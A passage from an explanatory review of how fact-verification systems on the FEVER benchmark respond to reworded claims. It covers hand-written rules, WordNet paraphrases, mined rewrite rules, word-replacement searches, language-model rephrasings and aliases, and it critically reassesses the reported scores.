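Thorne and colleagues report similar errors when a pattern moved an article to the wrong place. For instance, "The first James Bond film is a thriller" would become "There exists a thriller called The first James Bond film". A claim that contains "is a" twice causes a different problem. Standard regular expressions make the first `(.+)` as long as possible, so the split comes at the last "is a". "Bullitt is a film whose hero is a policeman" would then become "There exists a policeman called Bullitt is a film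 whose hero".

Thorne and Vlachos looked through 300 of the 1,000 claims in a sample submission that they had made with the rules. They rejected 30:

- 21 used "it" for a person.
- 8 came from claims with more complicated language than the rules allowed for.
- 1 came from an original claim that was already ungrammatical.

The 21 claims with "it" all come from the early template that put the subject's name after "it is called". With a politician in place of *Bullitt*, this template gives "There is a politician, it is called Barack Obama". Dropping "it is" fixes all such claims at once. This is an advantage of rules over automatic paraphrasing, where each error may have its own cause.

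Faulty sentences cannot explain the whole fall in scores. Label-preserving rules produced about 60% of the submission, or roughly 180 of the 300 claims. If all 30 faulty claims were among those 180, and each turned a right answer into a wrong one, scores would fall by about 17 points. UNC, UCL and Athene each lost more than 20. Papelo and the baselines lost less than 17, but the faulty claims probably had a much smaller effect than this worst case.

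This inspection looked mainly for sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense, so "There exists a cat called Trouble with the Curve" would have passed despite its doubtful label. Thorne and colleagues later checked labels as well and accepted 89.5% of a sample of about 100 rule-made claims, but they did not give a separate figure for the label-preserving rules.

The negating rules can also produce wrong labels. One of them changes "X was born in Y" to "X was never born". If the original claim is true, reversing its label is correct. If the original is false because it names the wrong city, the new claim is false too, and reversing the label would wrongly mark it SUPPORTED. A rule that is safe for supported claims may be unsafe for refuted ones, so the tester has to try it on both.

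### Changing the voice and swapping the roles

Thorne and Vlachos include changes between active and passive voice among their label-preserving rules. "Peter Yates directed Bullitt" and "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" mean the same thing even though the names are in opposite orders, because "was" and "by" mark Yates as the director in the second sentence. A tester can also move a phrase without changing the verb, turning "Peter Yates directed Bullitt in 1968" into "In 1968, Peter Yates directed Bullitt". Swapping only the names gives "Bullitt directed Peter Yates", which is false.

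Switching between active and passive voice usually preserves the meaning of FEVER claims, which state one fact about a named subject. It is more likely to change the meaning of claims with words like "every" and "one". For example, "Every member of the band wrote one song" is true if each member wrote a different song, but "One song was written by every member of the band" suggests a single song with several authors.

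A voice change is a good test only if the verifier is sensitive to word order. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) examined this in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* with three entailment models: decomposable attention, ESIM and a pretrained OpenAI transformer, which Malon also used to build Papelo. They trained the models on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

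A program found the doer and the object of the main verb, exchanged them and put the verb into the passive. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". To reverse the meaning, the program put the nouns back in their old places and kept the passive verb, which gave "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Kim and colleagues left out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", since if Ann met Bob then Bob met Ann. Label accuracy was as follows:

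| Entailment model | Original pairs | Passive | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.56% | 83.01% | 1.11% |
| ESIM | 87.86% | 80.77% | 1.39% |
| OpenAI transformer | 89.80% | 84.30% | 5.40% |

The models lost between 1.5 and 7 points on the passive sentences, although the comparison is rough because the program could convert the verb in only some of the original pairs. The last column shows that the models mostly ignored who did what to whom, so the passive column alone would overstate how well they handle a change of voice. Decomposable attention, whose output does not depend on word order, had the smallest loss on the passives and the worst score on the reversals.

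In the FEVER results, the baseline with decomposable attention lost 8.53 points on the label-preserving rewrites, although its entailment model ignores word order. It also lost accuracy when Thorne and Vlachos gave it gold evidence, so at least part of the loss must come from the words that the rules added or replaced, such as "exists", "called" and "director". Most rules change both the words and their order, so the results for the other systems do not show which change caused the harm.

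After Kim and colleagues added passives and reversals to the training data, ESIM and the transformer improved, getting more than 98% of the reversals right. Much of that success did not require comparing the two sentences, though. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 95.98% of the reversals right, presumably because reversing a sentence often makes it implausible, as when an umbrella uses a woman.

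They therefore made a harder test from FEVER by swapping names, so that "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". The wording of the new claim gives no sign that it is false. No model trained on ordinary FEVER pairs got more than 4.35% of these claims right. Adding examples with swapped names to the training data raised the transformer to 75.36%, ESIM to 62.32% and decomposable attention to 14.49%. The test had only 69 examples, so these percentages are rough.

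Testers should pair each change from active to passive voice with a reversal, which swaps the subject and object. A verifier that processes the sentence correctly keeps its verdict for the passive version and changes it for the reversal. If it keeps its verdict for both, it passed the rewriting test because it ignores word order.

### Shuffled words and newer verifiers

Mamta and Cocarascu tested language models on FEVER claims with small changes. One change, which they call jumbling, puts a claim's words in random order. In their example, "Oscar Isaac did not act in X-Men" becomes "Oscar Isaac not did act in X-Men", which a reader can still understand. But shuffling the claim about Lois and Lola Lane can produce its opposite, and most orders of a nine-word sentence are not English.

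Mamta and Cocarascu treat all their changes as label-preserving and report no check by human readers. Liu and colleagues list jumbling among word-level changes that alter the meaning. That seems more accurate for jumbling, although their list also includes contractions and numbers written out as words. A jumbled claim also breaks FEVER's rule that claims must be grammatical.

The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which are small by present standards, and a BERT model trained on FEVER. Each received the evidence along with the claim, so the test did not include retrieval. Some prompts gave only instructions, some added six worked examples, and some asked the model to think step by step. The next table shows label accuracy on the unaltered claims, the shuffled claims, and claims in which a program had shortened phrases like "did not" to "didn't".

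| Model and prompt | Unaltered | Contractions | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 57.43% | 47.55% | 35.71% |
| Llama, with examples | 66.63% | 63.25% | 48.69% |
| Mistral, instructions only | 72.73% | 70.32% | 60.33% |
| Mistral, with examples | 83.82% | 81.87% | 59.85% |
| Mistral, step by step | 81.11% | 75.99% | 58.08% |
| Gemma, step by step | 72.07% | 66.39% | 52.22% |
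| BERT, trained on FEVER | 94.01% | 81.36% | 73.15% |

Gemma's other results are missing here because two tables in the paper disagree about which belong to the prompts with examples.

The contractions column is a rough control. Few FEVER claims contain anything to contract, and "didn't" means the same as "did not", so accuracy should hardly change. BERT nevertheless lost almost 13 points. It also scored between 81% and 82% on several other minor changes, which suggests that something other than the changes themselves lowered its score, perhaps a difference in how the program prepared the altered claims. Shuffling lowered BERT's accuracy by about 21 points measured from the unaltered claims, but by about 8 measured from the contractions column. The choice of baseline matters much less for Mistral with examples, which lost about 24 and 22 points respectively.

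Even a drop in accuracy that does come from shuffling is hard to interpret. If a shuffled claim no longer has a definite meaning, NOT ENOUGH INFO is a sensible answer, but it is scored as an error whenever the original label was SUPPORTED or REFUTED. A model that still gives the original label may have guessed the intended sentence from the words, as a human reader would, or it may never have used the word order. When Mamta and Cocarascu put altered claims among the examples in Mistral's prompt, its accuracy on shuffled claims rose from 59.85% to 69.01%. This shows that a model can learn to label scrambled text more accurately, but not that it would handle a well-formed passive any better.

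None of their changes switches between active and passive voice or reorders a sentence while keeping it grammatical. There may be no published test of rules like Thorne and Vlachos's on a verifier built in 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 38 ways of attacking the claim, conclude that verifiers based on large language models still need testing against more varied rules. Research has meanwhile moved towards other methods. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) describes a shift from changing single tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads) to fluent rewrites by large language models. Such rewrites usually change vocabulary and structure together, so it is unclear which change caused a wrong verdict.

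Running the old rules again would be easy, because Thorne and Vlachos published them along with their code. The main difficulty would be that FEVER has been public since 2018, so a recent language model may have been trained on its claims and labels, much as UCL's system had been exposed to the development data. The model could then do well on the original claims from memory and worse on the rewrites, which would look like sensitivity to wording. New claims, written to the same patterns from Wikipedia pages created after the model was trained, would avoid this.

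## Replacing words and generating paraphrases

A hand-written rule changes only the claims that match its pattern, and Thorne and Vlachos's rules matched 27% of the development claims. Programs that replace single words or rephrase the whole sentence can change almost any claim. But the more freely a program can rewrite a claim, the harder it is to tell whether the verifier made a mistake or the rewrite is faulty.

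### Synonyms from WordNet

For their 2019 comparison of attacks, Thorne and colleagues built a paraphraser on WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense of a word. The program replaces nouns and adjectives in a claim with words from every set they belong to. WordNet lists words in their dictionary form, so "won two prizes" might become "won two award". To fix this, the program translates the result into another language and back. A translation model usually produces well-formed English, so it should return "won two awards". Finally, the program applies the translation-probability filter, which keeps only the middle half of the paraphrases.

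The program does not determine which sense of a word the claim uses. In WordNet, "director" can mean someone who makes films, a member of a company's board or the conductor of an orchestra. "Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt" could therefore become "Peter Yates is the conductor of Bullitt" and keep the label SUPPORTED. Thorne and colleagues found words in the wrong sense in the output, along with many grammatical errors. Some paraphrases also broke FEVER's rules by replacing a name with a pronoun, so "Jennifer Lee directed Frozen" might become "She directed Frozen".

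The six systems had an average FEVER score of 34.35% on 1,000 of these paraphrases, against 55.21% on unaltered claims that Thorne and colleagues drew at random from the same data. This 21-point fall does not necessarily show that verifiers handle synonyms worse than the original words, because only 34% of the paraphrases in a hand-checked sample were sound. If the systems did as well as usual on the sound third, they would average 34.35% overall by getting about 24% of the faulty claims right. That is quite possible, since many of the faulty claims have a wrong label or lack the name of their subject.

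A tester who still wants to use WordNet can avoid the worst errors by replacing only words that have a single sense and swapping each name for a placeholder before translating.

### Rules mined from a verifier's mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules (SEARs) in 2018. A program looks for paraphrases that change a model's answer and turns them into general replacement rules. According to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the method has five steps:

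1. Take each sentence that the model labels correctly and generate paraphrases of it, until one changes the model's answer or the paraphrases drift too far from the original.
2. Compare each paraphrase that changed the answer with its original and write the difference as a rule. A rule can include a part of speech, as in "what" plus a noun becoming "which" plus the same noun.
3. Discard the rules that do not preserve meaning.
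4. Choose rules one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most sentences the earlier choices do not cover.
5. Show the chosen rules to a person, who picks those that reveal real faults in the model.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes rule selection in terms of flip rate, which is how often applying a rule changes the model's answer.

Thorne and colleagues applied three sets of such rules to FEVER. They mined two sets from UNC's mistakes, one using all 9,999 development claims and the other a sample of 1,000. The third set came from Ribeiro's work on a classifier of film reviews. The number of model queries needed to mine the rules grows with the square of the number of claims, so ten times as many claims should take about a hundred times as long. In practice, the 1,000 claims took about a day and the 9,999 took over two months.

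One rule from the film reviews replaces "movie" with "film", and it worked well. "Bullitt is a film directed by Phillip D'Antoni" keeps the original meaning. But it is an easy test, because Wikipedia's sentence about *Bullitt* also uses "film", so the rewrite brings the claim closer to its evidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" would be a harder test because it would move the claim further from its evidence.

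Rules that changed small words caused most of the problems. All three sets often replaced "a" with "the", which turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" into "Bullitt is the movie directed by Peter Yates", which seems to imply that he directed only one. Other rules deleted "only". The evidence for the FEVER claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" refutes it by giving his worldwide sales. Without "only", the claim may well be true, but its label is still REFUTED.

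These errors occur partly because the search keeps whatever changes the model's answer, and changing a sentence's meaning reliably does that, even with an accurate model. An overall similarity score is a weak defence, since dropping "only" can change the meaning while leaving nearly all of the sentence in place. The person in the last step would probably have rejected the worst rules, but Thorne and colleagues describe only the automatic selection.

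The next table gives each system's FEVER score on 1,000 claims from each method. Thorne and colleagues publish only the average across systems for their random sample of unaltered claims, so the "unaltered" column instead shows scores on the original claims that their hand-written rules matched. The average of that column is within half a point of the random sample's average.

| System | Unaltered (stand-in) | WordNet paraphrases | SEARs, 9,999 claims | SEARs, 1,000 claims | SEARs, film reviews |
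|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 73.87% | 44.24% | 58.26% | 62.66% | 68.67% |
| UNC | 68.77% | 39.44% | 47.85% | 53.35% | 64.56% |
| UCL | 67.37% | 35.64% | 50.15% | 55.06% | 62.86% |
| Athene | 62.76% | 38.24% | 46.75% | 48.05% | 62.26% |
| Baseline with ESIM | 32.83% | 27.83% | 28.13% | 31.03% | 31.03% |
| Baseline with decomposable attention | 27.73% | 20.72% | 21.82% | 26.43% | 26.43% |
| Average | 55.56% | 34.35% | 42.16% | 46.10% | 52.64% |

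UNC lost about 21 points on the rules from all 9,999 claims, more than any other system, as expected, since the rules come from its own mistakes. Papelo, UCL and Athene lost between 15 and 18 points. Either the systems share some weaknesses, or the faulty claims, which made up more than a third of the sample people checked, lowered every score. The rules from film reviews lowered the contest systems' scores by between 0.5 and 5.2 points. With 1,000 claims, chance can move a score by about three points, so most of that loss could be noise.

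Both baselines have exactly the same scores in the last two columns. Since the claims are different, a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. If so, one of the two averages is slightly off.

Papelo scored between 5 and 16 points lower on the SEARs claims than on unaltered claims from the same data. Thorne and colleagues conclude instead that the SEARs claims improved its score, because they compare it with the roughly 57% Papelo scored in the 2018 contest, which used other claims.

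In the original work on SEARs, the mined rules changed the model's answer more often than rules that experts wrote by hand. On FEVER, the hand-written rules lowered the average score more than the mined rules did, to 36.84%. The two results do not conflict, because most of the hand-written FEVER rules negate the claim instead of rewording it.

### Replacing words until the answer changes

Hidey and colleagues searched for the best replacement words for each claim separately instead of using general rules. They used a genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The algorithm makes many copies of a claim and replaces a word in each. It favours the copies that most reduce the model's confidence in the right label, mixes words from pairs of them to form new copies, replaces more words, and repeats until the model's predicted label changes. Candidate words come from word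 vectors, lists of numbers that place related words close together. Ordinary word vectors also put "north" near "south", so the method uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

The search had to fool a classifier trained on claims and their gold evidence. Replacements included "established" for "created" and "chief" for "leader". Both pairs are interchangeable only in some sentences. For example, someone can create or establish a company, but a novelist who created a character did not establish her. Hidey and colleagues then removed ungrammatical and wrongly labelled claims by hand.

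They allowed broader and narrower terms as well as synonyms. Replacing "film" with "documentary" makes a claim stronger, and replacing it with "work" makes it weaker, so even after the hand check some of these rewrites preserve the claim's label but not its meaning. A verifier that misjudges the "documentary" version has still made an error, but it may have failed to connect documentaries with films, which is more a gap in world knowledge than a reliance on particular words.

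Hidey and colleagues report the raw potency of these claims, meaning the average share on which the contest systems failed to earn a FEVER score, with no adjustment for faulty claims. It was 70% for 92 supported claims, 70% for 57 refuted claims and 38% for 25 claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. The lower figure fits the tendency, which Papelo showed on the hand-written rules, to fall back on NOT ENOUGH INFO when a claim looks unfamiliar, because that label is correct only for these 25 claims.

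All three figures are error rates, not drops in performance, because Hidey and colleagues did not run the systems on the same claims before replacing the words. The systems would have failed on some of those claims anyway. The figures from FEVER 2.0, the 2019 contest to which they submitted the claims, also lack this comparison. Thorne and colleagues counted only the 71 word-replacement claims that they had judged correct, and the eight systems averaged a label accuracy of 29.08% and a FEVER score of 28.87% on them. By the usual measure, the same eight systems average 58.34% on the ordinary test claims of 2018. The gap of almost 30 points makes a real drop likely, but the two sets of claims differ in more than their wording.

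The 29% label accuracy measures how verifiers do on the worst replacements a program could find, since the search kept claims on which a related model had already failed. For that reason, it shouldn't be compared with guessing among three labels, although it is lower than guessing would achieve. Verifiers would probably do much better on claims with a randomly chosen synonym.

On the half of the claims the contest released for development, Hidey and colleagues' improved system retrieved the gold evidence for 75.71% but labeled only 29.76% correctly, so missing evidence was not the main cause of its errors. This was to be expected, because the search had targeted a classifier that already had the gold evidence.

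### Claims reworded with borrowed vocabulary

In FEVER 2.0, the team TMLab rewrote Wikipedia sentences using terms from texts outside the evidence, much as someone might describe the film *Bullitt* in the vocabulary of a motoring magazine. The rewrites were not restricted to a list of permitted words or a fixed structure.

Thorne and colleagues included nine of these claims in their analysis. Across eight systems, average label accuracy was 43.06% and the FEVER score was zero. So 31 of the 72 answers had the right label, but none of those came with a complete set of correct evidence. All 31 must have been SUPPORTED or REFUTED, since a correct NOT ENOUGH INFO would have counted towards the FEVER score.

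The borrowed terms probably led the systems to the wrong pages or sentences, in which case some of the right labels were guesses. Thorne and colleagues add that classifying the claims correctly requires combining information from several Wikipedia pages. That would lower the FEVER score whatever the wording, as the two-sentence proof about Lily James showed. Nobody tested the systems on plainly worded versions of the same nine claims, so either the wording or the need to combine pages could explain the score of zero. The zero is also less striking than it looks, because a verifier that succeeds on a quarter of such claims would still fail on all nine about 8% of the time.

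The test would be easy to repeat properly. Every claim started as a Wikipedia sentence, so a tester could submit a plain version of that sentence along with the paraphrase and count how often the two get different answers.

### Rewriting with language models

Large language models paraphrase far more fluently than the tools of 2019, and anyone can use them. Wu and colleagues asked whether ordinary use of such a model, with no intention to mislead, changes a verifier's answers. Their data consist of 788 claims from scientific papers, each paired with a table or figure that supports it and an altered version that refutes it. Because every claim appears once with each verdict, the test avoids a problem with ordinary datasets, where supported and refuted claims may differ in style and so confound a test of style.

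OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rewrote the claims. In five conditions, it rephrased the whole claim to correct the grammar, improve the flow, match the style of a particular conference, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. Each prompt ended with an instruction not to alter the facts. In two other conditions, the model only inserted a single word, either a cautious one like "approximately" or a decorative one like "noteworthy".

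Eleven open models that can read images then judged each claim against each picture ten times. The share of "support" answers served as the model's confidence. Wu and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if the model accepted it with the supporting picture and rejected it with the refuting one. The next table gives the share of claims that met this condition. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. The table omits the conference style and the decorative word because neither produced a significant change in any model.

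| Model | Unaltered | Grammar | Flow | Impress reviewers | Cautious tone | One cautious word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 54.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.0% | 58.5% | 57.9%* | 56.5%* | 55.7%* | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 57.1% | 56.6% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.9% | 56.8% |
| InternVL3 2B | 4.1% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 20.8% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.3% | 13.5%* | 17.3% |
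| InternVL3 38B | 33.8% | 29.6% | 30.7% | 29.4% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 35.3% | 36.2% | 40.1%* | 35.3% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 25.9% | 28.6% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 45.2% | 45.3% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.6% | 52.9% | 51.8% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.7% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 61.9% |

Across all seven conditions, accuracy fell significantly in four of 77 comparisons and rose significantly in one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to rewriting, which seems fair for the better models. Stable accuracy means less for a weak model such as InternVL3 2B, which answered "support" 84% of the time with supporting pictures and 81% of the time with refuting ones. It hardly used the evidence, so a change of wording could do little to lower its accuracy. InternVL3 38B lost 6.5 points with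 the cautious tone, but Wu and colleagues had results for only part of the data for this model, which makes a real loss harder to confirm.

The models' confidence shifted more consistently. A cautious tone made all eleven models more inclined to answer "support", by 2 to 6 percentage points with supporting pictures and by 2 to 9 points with refuting ones. With refuting pictures, a single cautious word produced a shift of 1 to 4 points in every model. Part of the shift is reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is true of more tables than "46.6%". When Wu and colleagues excluded the rewrites that their rule for hedges flagged, the shift in Qwen3-VL 8B barely shrank. This does not prove that the model reacts to tone alone, because annotators still saw a change of meaning in more than a fifth of the cautious rewrites that passed the rule.

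Rewriting to impress reviewers had the opposite effect, significantly lowering six of the eleven models' confidence in supported claims. Shifts of a few points rarely changed a verdict because, for most claims, nearly all ten answers already agreed.

Stable accuracy can also hide changed answers, since a claim that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. Rewriting changed the majority answer for 2.4% to 16.8% of claims, depending on the model and the condition. For one claim about bacteria in clinical samples, it raised the number of correct "support" answers from Qwen3-VL 8B from zero to nine out of ten. The original claim ended awkwardly in "than cultures by media", and the rewrite explained that the comparison was with bacteria found in culture media.

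Some of those changes would have happened without any rewriting. The models sample their answers at random, so a claim with six "support" answers out of ten may get four the next time. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changes when the same claim goes through twice. Correcting the grammar, which leaves most claims almost as they were, changed between 2.9% and 12.3% of the answers, which roughly indicates how much is chance. A repeat of the test should run the unaltered claims twice and subtract the rate at which their answers change.

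The study gave the models their evidence, so it could not show whether rewriting harms retrieval. Its largest verifier had 38 billion parameters. The rewriting model was not trying to change any answer, and a test with rewrites intended to change answers gives very different figures.

### Searching for a rewrite that works

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on text classifiers that includes a task made from FEVER. This task keeps only the supported and refuted claims and puts each one in a single text with its gold evidence, so the classifier chooses between two labels and retrieves nothing. An attack may change the evidence as well as the claim, whereas in FEVER itself the Wikipedia text is fixed. BODEGA's results on FEVER therefore do not isolate the effect of rewording a claim.

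Each attack gets a score between 0 and 1 for every text:

score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The character score falls with the number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into the other. This suits attacks that replace a few words, but it penalises reordering. For example, the rewrite "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" would get a poor character score even though it preserves the meaning. For a test of rewording, confusion and a human check of meaning are more useful than the combined score.

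An example that Przybyła and colleagues give of a good attack shows why a human check is needed. In a sentence from another of BODEGA's tasks, the program BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite the hysteria of the left" with "Given the hysteria of the left", which makes the hysteria a reason for the sentence's conclusion instead of an obstacle to it. BERT-ATTACK uses the language model BERT to find words that fit a gap, and a word can fit while reversing the meaning.

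*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compares such word replacement with rewriting by a language model. Its program, TREPAT, prompts a small language model for rephrasings and can use them whole. The full version splits each rephrasing into separate edits, such as "surge in" for "rise of", and adds them to the original until the classifier's answer changes. Because it stops there, the final text usually has fewer changes than a whole rephrasing. Every attack had at most 50 attempts per text. The results below are for a BERT classifier on 405 FEVER claims with their evidence, and the semantic score is an average over the successful attacks.

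| Attack | Kind of change | Answers changed | Semantic score | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | single words | 30.86% | 0.76 | 46.6 |
| BERT-ATTACK, faster version | single words | 16.79% | 0.75 | 45.5 |
| BeamAttack | single words | 10.12% | 0.90 | 49.5 |
| TREPAT, full version | small edits from rephrasings | 44.44% | 0.82 | 33.6 |
| TREPAT, simple version | whole rephrasings | 64.44% | 0.73 | 25.3 |

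The word-replacement programs look weak partly because 50 attempts is too few for them, as they normally use hundreds or thousands. Informal rephrasings did best on the FEVER texts, and Przybyła and colleagues connect this with the encyclopaedic style of the originals.

Two linguists compared successful rewrites from TREPAT with those from the best word-replacement program, without knowing which was which. On the FEVER texts, they thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 65.82% of the cases where they had a preference. They found the word replacements more natural in 59.52%, because the language model sometimes repeated information or put a phrase in the wrong place. These comparisons do not measure how many rewrites of either kind kept the meaning, so the 64.44% is an upper limit on how often the classifier gave different answers to texts with the same meaning.

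Unlike the contest figures, these percentages compare each answer to the new text with the answer to the original, which serves as a control. They are much higher than the flip rates in the study by Wu and colleagues mainly because the program could try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, 50 attempts would succeed for about 64% of the texts. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and evidence also differ, but a verifier that is stable under one rewrite can still fail under the worst of fifty. Testers should therefore report separately the share of answers that change after a single rewrite and the share that change within a stated number of attempts.

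## Calling people, places and things by other names

An alias is another name for the same person, place or thing. Swapping in an alias differs from replacing an ordinary word because most verifiers search by name. A claim about *Bullitt* that says "film" instead of "movie" still contains the title that leads to the right page. But if a claim about the singer Lana Del Rey uses her legal name, Elizabeth Woolridge Grant, it no longer contains the title of her page.

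### Why an alias can stop a verifier early

Hanselowski and colleagues treat document search as entity linking, or matching a name in a text to the thing it refers to. Each Wikipedia article covers one thing, usually under its best-known name, so a claim that uses another name may not match the article's title.

A search of the full text can still find the page, because Wikipedia biographies often give both names in the first sentence. The article on the music producer Murda Beatz opens with his real name, Shane Lee Lindstrom. But a later step may discard the page. The system of Hidey and colleagues ranks candidate pages with a BERT model whose only input is the claim and the page title, since whole articles are too long for BERT. They expected the model to learn to check whether the title appears in the claim. When the claim uses an alias, the model can rely only on BERT's associations between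 the two names.

### A deer with two names

An alias can also cause trouble after the verifier has found the right page. For the 2019 FEVER 2.0 contest, Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, wrote the claim "Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer", which is SUPPORTED. To verify it, a system has to do three things:

1. Find the page on the reserve. This is easy because the claim contains the page's title.
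2. Select two sentences. One lists the animals with significant populations there, including the "barasingha" but not "swamp deer". The other explains that the barasingha is also known as the swamp deer.
3. Combine the sentences to conclude that the reserve has many swamp deer.

Kim and Allan expected verifiers to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. But a verifier could answer SUPPORTED without connecting the two names, because the list repeats the words "has a significant population of". That answer would raise label accuracy, but it would raise the FEVER score only if the verifier also returned the sentence that links the names.

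Replacing a name can change which gold evidence a claim needs. If the original claim says "barasingha", the list alone supports it. A tester who replaces the name and copies the old evidence will give full credit to verifiers that never found the sentence linking the two names, so that sentence has to go into the new evidence set. A control claim about an animal the page does not mention also helps. A verifier that answers SUPPORTED for that claim too is probably ignoring which animal the claim names.

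Kim and Allan wrote only nine alias claims, including the swamp deer claim. Eight are SUPPORTED and one is REFUTED. For each, they found a Wikipedia sentence that gives two names for something fairly obscure, then took another sentence about the same thing and replaced one name with the other. They chose obscure things because a neural network may have learned the alternative names of famous ones from its training text.

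The contest organisers reported a raw potency of 79.66% for the whole submission, so on average the verifiers failed on about four claims in five. They did not score Kim and Allan separately on each type of claim. Of the 203 claims submitted, 100 compare the areas of regions, so one can infer almost nothing about the aliases from the overall figure. Annotators checked five of the alias claims and accepted three. The paper gives the acceptance rate as 57% instead of 60%, apparently because several rates are in the wrong rows of its table.

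Even a separate score would have been very imprecise. If a verifier got six of the nine claims right, its true success rate on such claims could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%.

### The Honeymoon claim

Hidey and colleagues give the example "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", which uses another name for Lana Del Rey, whose page the verifier needs. Their full system found the pages "Lana Del Rey" and "Honeymoon (Lana Del Rey album)". Their baseline wrongly chose the page "Honeymoon", which is not about the album.

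The full system chooses pages one at a time, and each choice can depend on earlier ones. This may have helped, since the album's full page title contains the singer's stage name. Both systems also used Google, which probably returns the singer's page for a search on her legal name, and a verifier that can search only Wikipedia doesn't have that help.

The example does not isolate the effect of the alias, because the album's title is also an ordinary word. The baseline might have chosen "Honeymoon" even if the claim had named Lana Del Rey. A tester can separate the two difficulties by writing four claims, two about *Honeymoon* and two about an album of hers with a unique title, using her stage name in one claim of each pair and her legal name in the other. If the verifier fails only when the claim uses the legal name, the alias is the likely cause.

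Hidey and colleagues use this claim to illustrate those that require evidence about more than one thing, but they do not report which label either system gave it. On their claims of that type, the full system had higher evidence recall than the baseline (45.35% against 29.07%) but lower label accuracy (33.72% against 55.81%).

### Ambiguous names

Several things can also share one name, so the verifier has to work out which of them a claim is about. Hidey and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity with claims such as "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist", which is true of a British campaigner but not of the better-known American actress. They started with FEVER claims containing a name that has a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists articles on things that share the name. They then wrote a new claim about something on that list.

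On the half of these claims released for development, their baseline had an evidence recall of 62.5% and their full system had 79.17%. These percentages fit a set of 24 claims, which would make the gap four claims. On average, the contest systems failed to earn a FEVER score on 50% of all 46 ambiguous-name claims.

These figures don't measure aliasing, because the claims use the name in the page's title. Matching titles can find the pages for both Kate Hudsons, and the verifier then has to choose between them. With an alias, the right page may not be among the candidates. The claims also aren't rewrites, because a claim about the campaigner doesn't restate one about the actress, so there is no original verdict to compare it with. All 46 claims are labelled SUPPORTED, which favours verifiers that lean towards that label.

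Nie and colleagues measured how much better ranking of candidate pages can help when a claim's evidence includes a page with a clarifying label in its title, such as "Savages (band)". These claims make up a little over 10% of the development set. With title matching alone and five pages per claim, the best possible FEVER score, assuming no mistakes in later stages, was 60.15% for these claims and 88.86% for the whole set. Ranking the candidate pages with a neural network raised the first figure to 87.93%, and ranking them by page views raised it to 85.61%. Ranking cannot recover a page that an alias has kept out of the candidates.

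Page views probably work well on FEVER because its claims come from popular pages. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested less popular things on a much larger scale, using 39,492 true and false claims about people and things that share names. For example, one "Abe Lincoln" is the president and another is a trombonist. A TF-IDF search put the right page first for 28.5% of claims about the most-viewed person with a given name, but for only 8.2% of claims about the others. BLINK, a program that links names to Wikipedia pages, got 64.4% right for the most-viewed people and 49.0% for the others.

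The names came from lists of aliases, so some of these claims also test aliasing. For example, "Abe Lincoln" is not the title of the president's page. The results combine claims that use a page's title with claims that use another name, so they cannot show how much harm the aliases did.

### Claims that leave the name out

Other claims contain no name for the verifier to search for. Kim and Allan wrote ten of these, including "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents". Harvard's page refutes this claim because it mentions eight presidents, but the claim does not contain the word "Harvard". The claim makes sense on its own, unlike one in which a pronoun has replaced the name.

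While preparing their submission, Kim and Allan also tried "More than 10 people have walked on the moon" on seven earlier verifiers. Three gave the right label, SUPPORTED, but none of the three returned the evidence they had chosen. Other sentences could also support the claim, so this doesn't prove that the three labels were guesses.

*Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) uses search to identify people and things that a claim doesn't name. A language model splits the claim into smaller statements and marks each unnamed thing as unknown. For example, it would mark "one of the hosts of the 2012 KBS Drama Awards" and then write a search question to find out who that was. This is unlikely to help with "Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", because that is a name and the model is only meant to mark unnamed things.

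### Larger tests with lists of aliases

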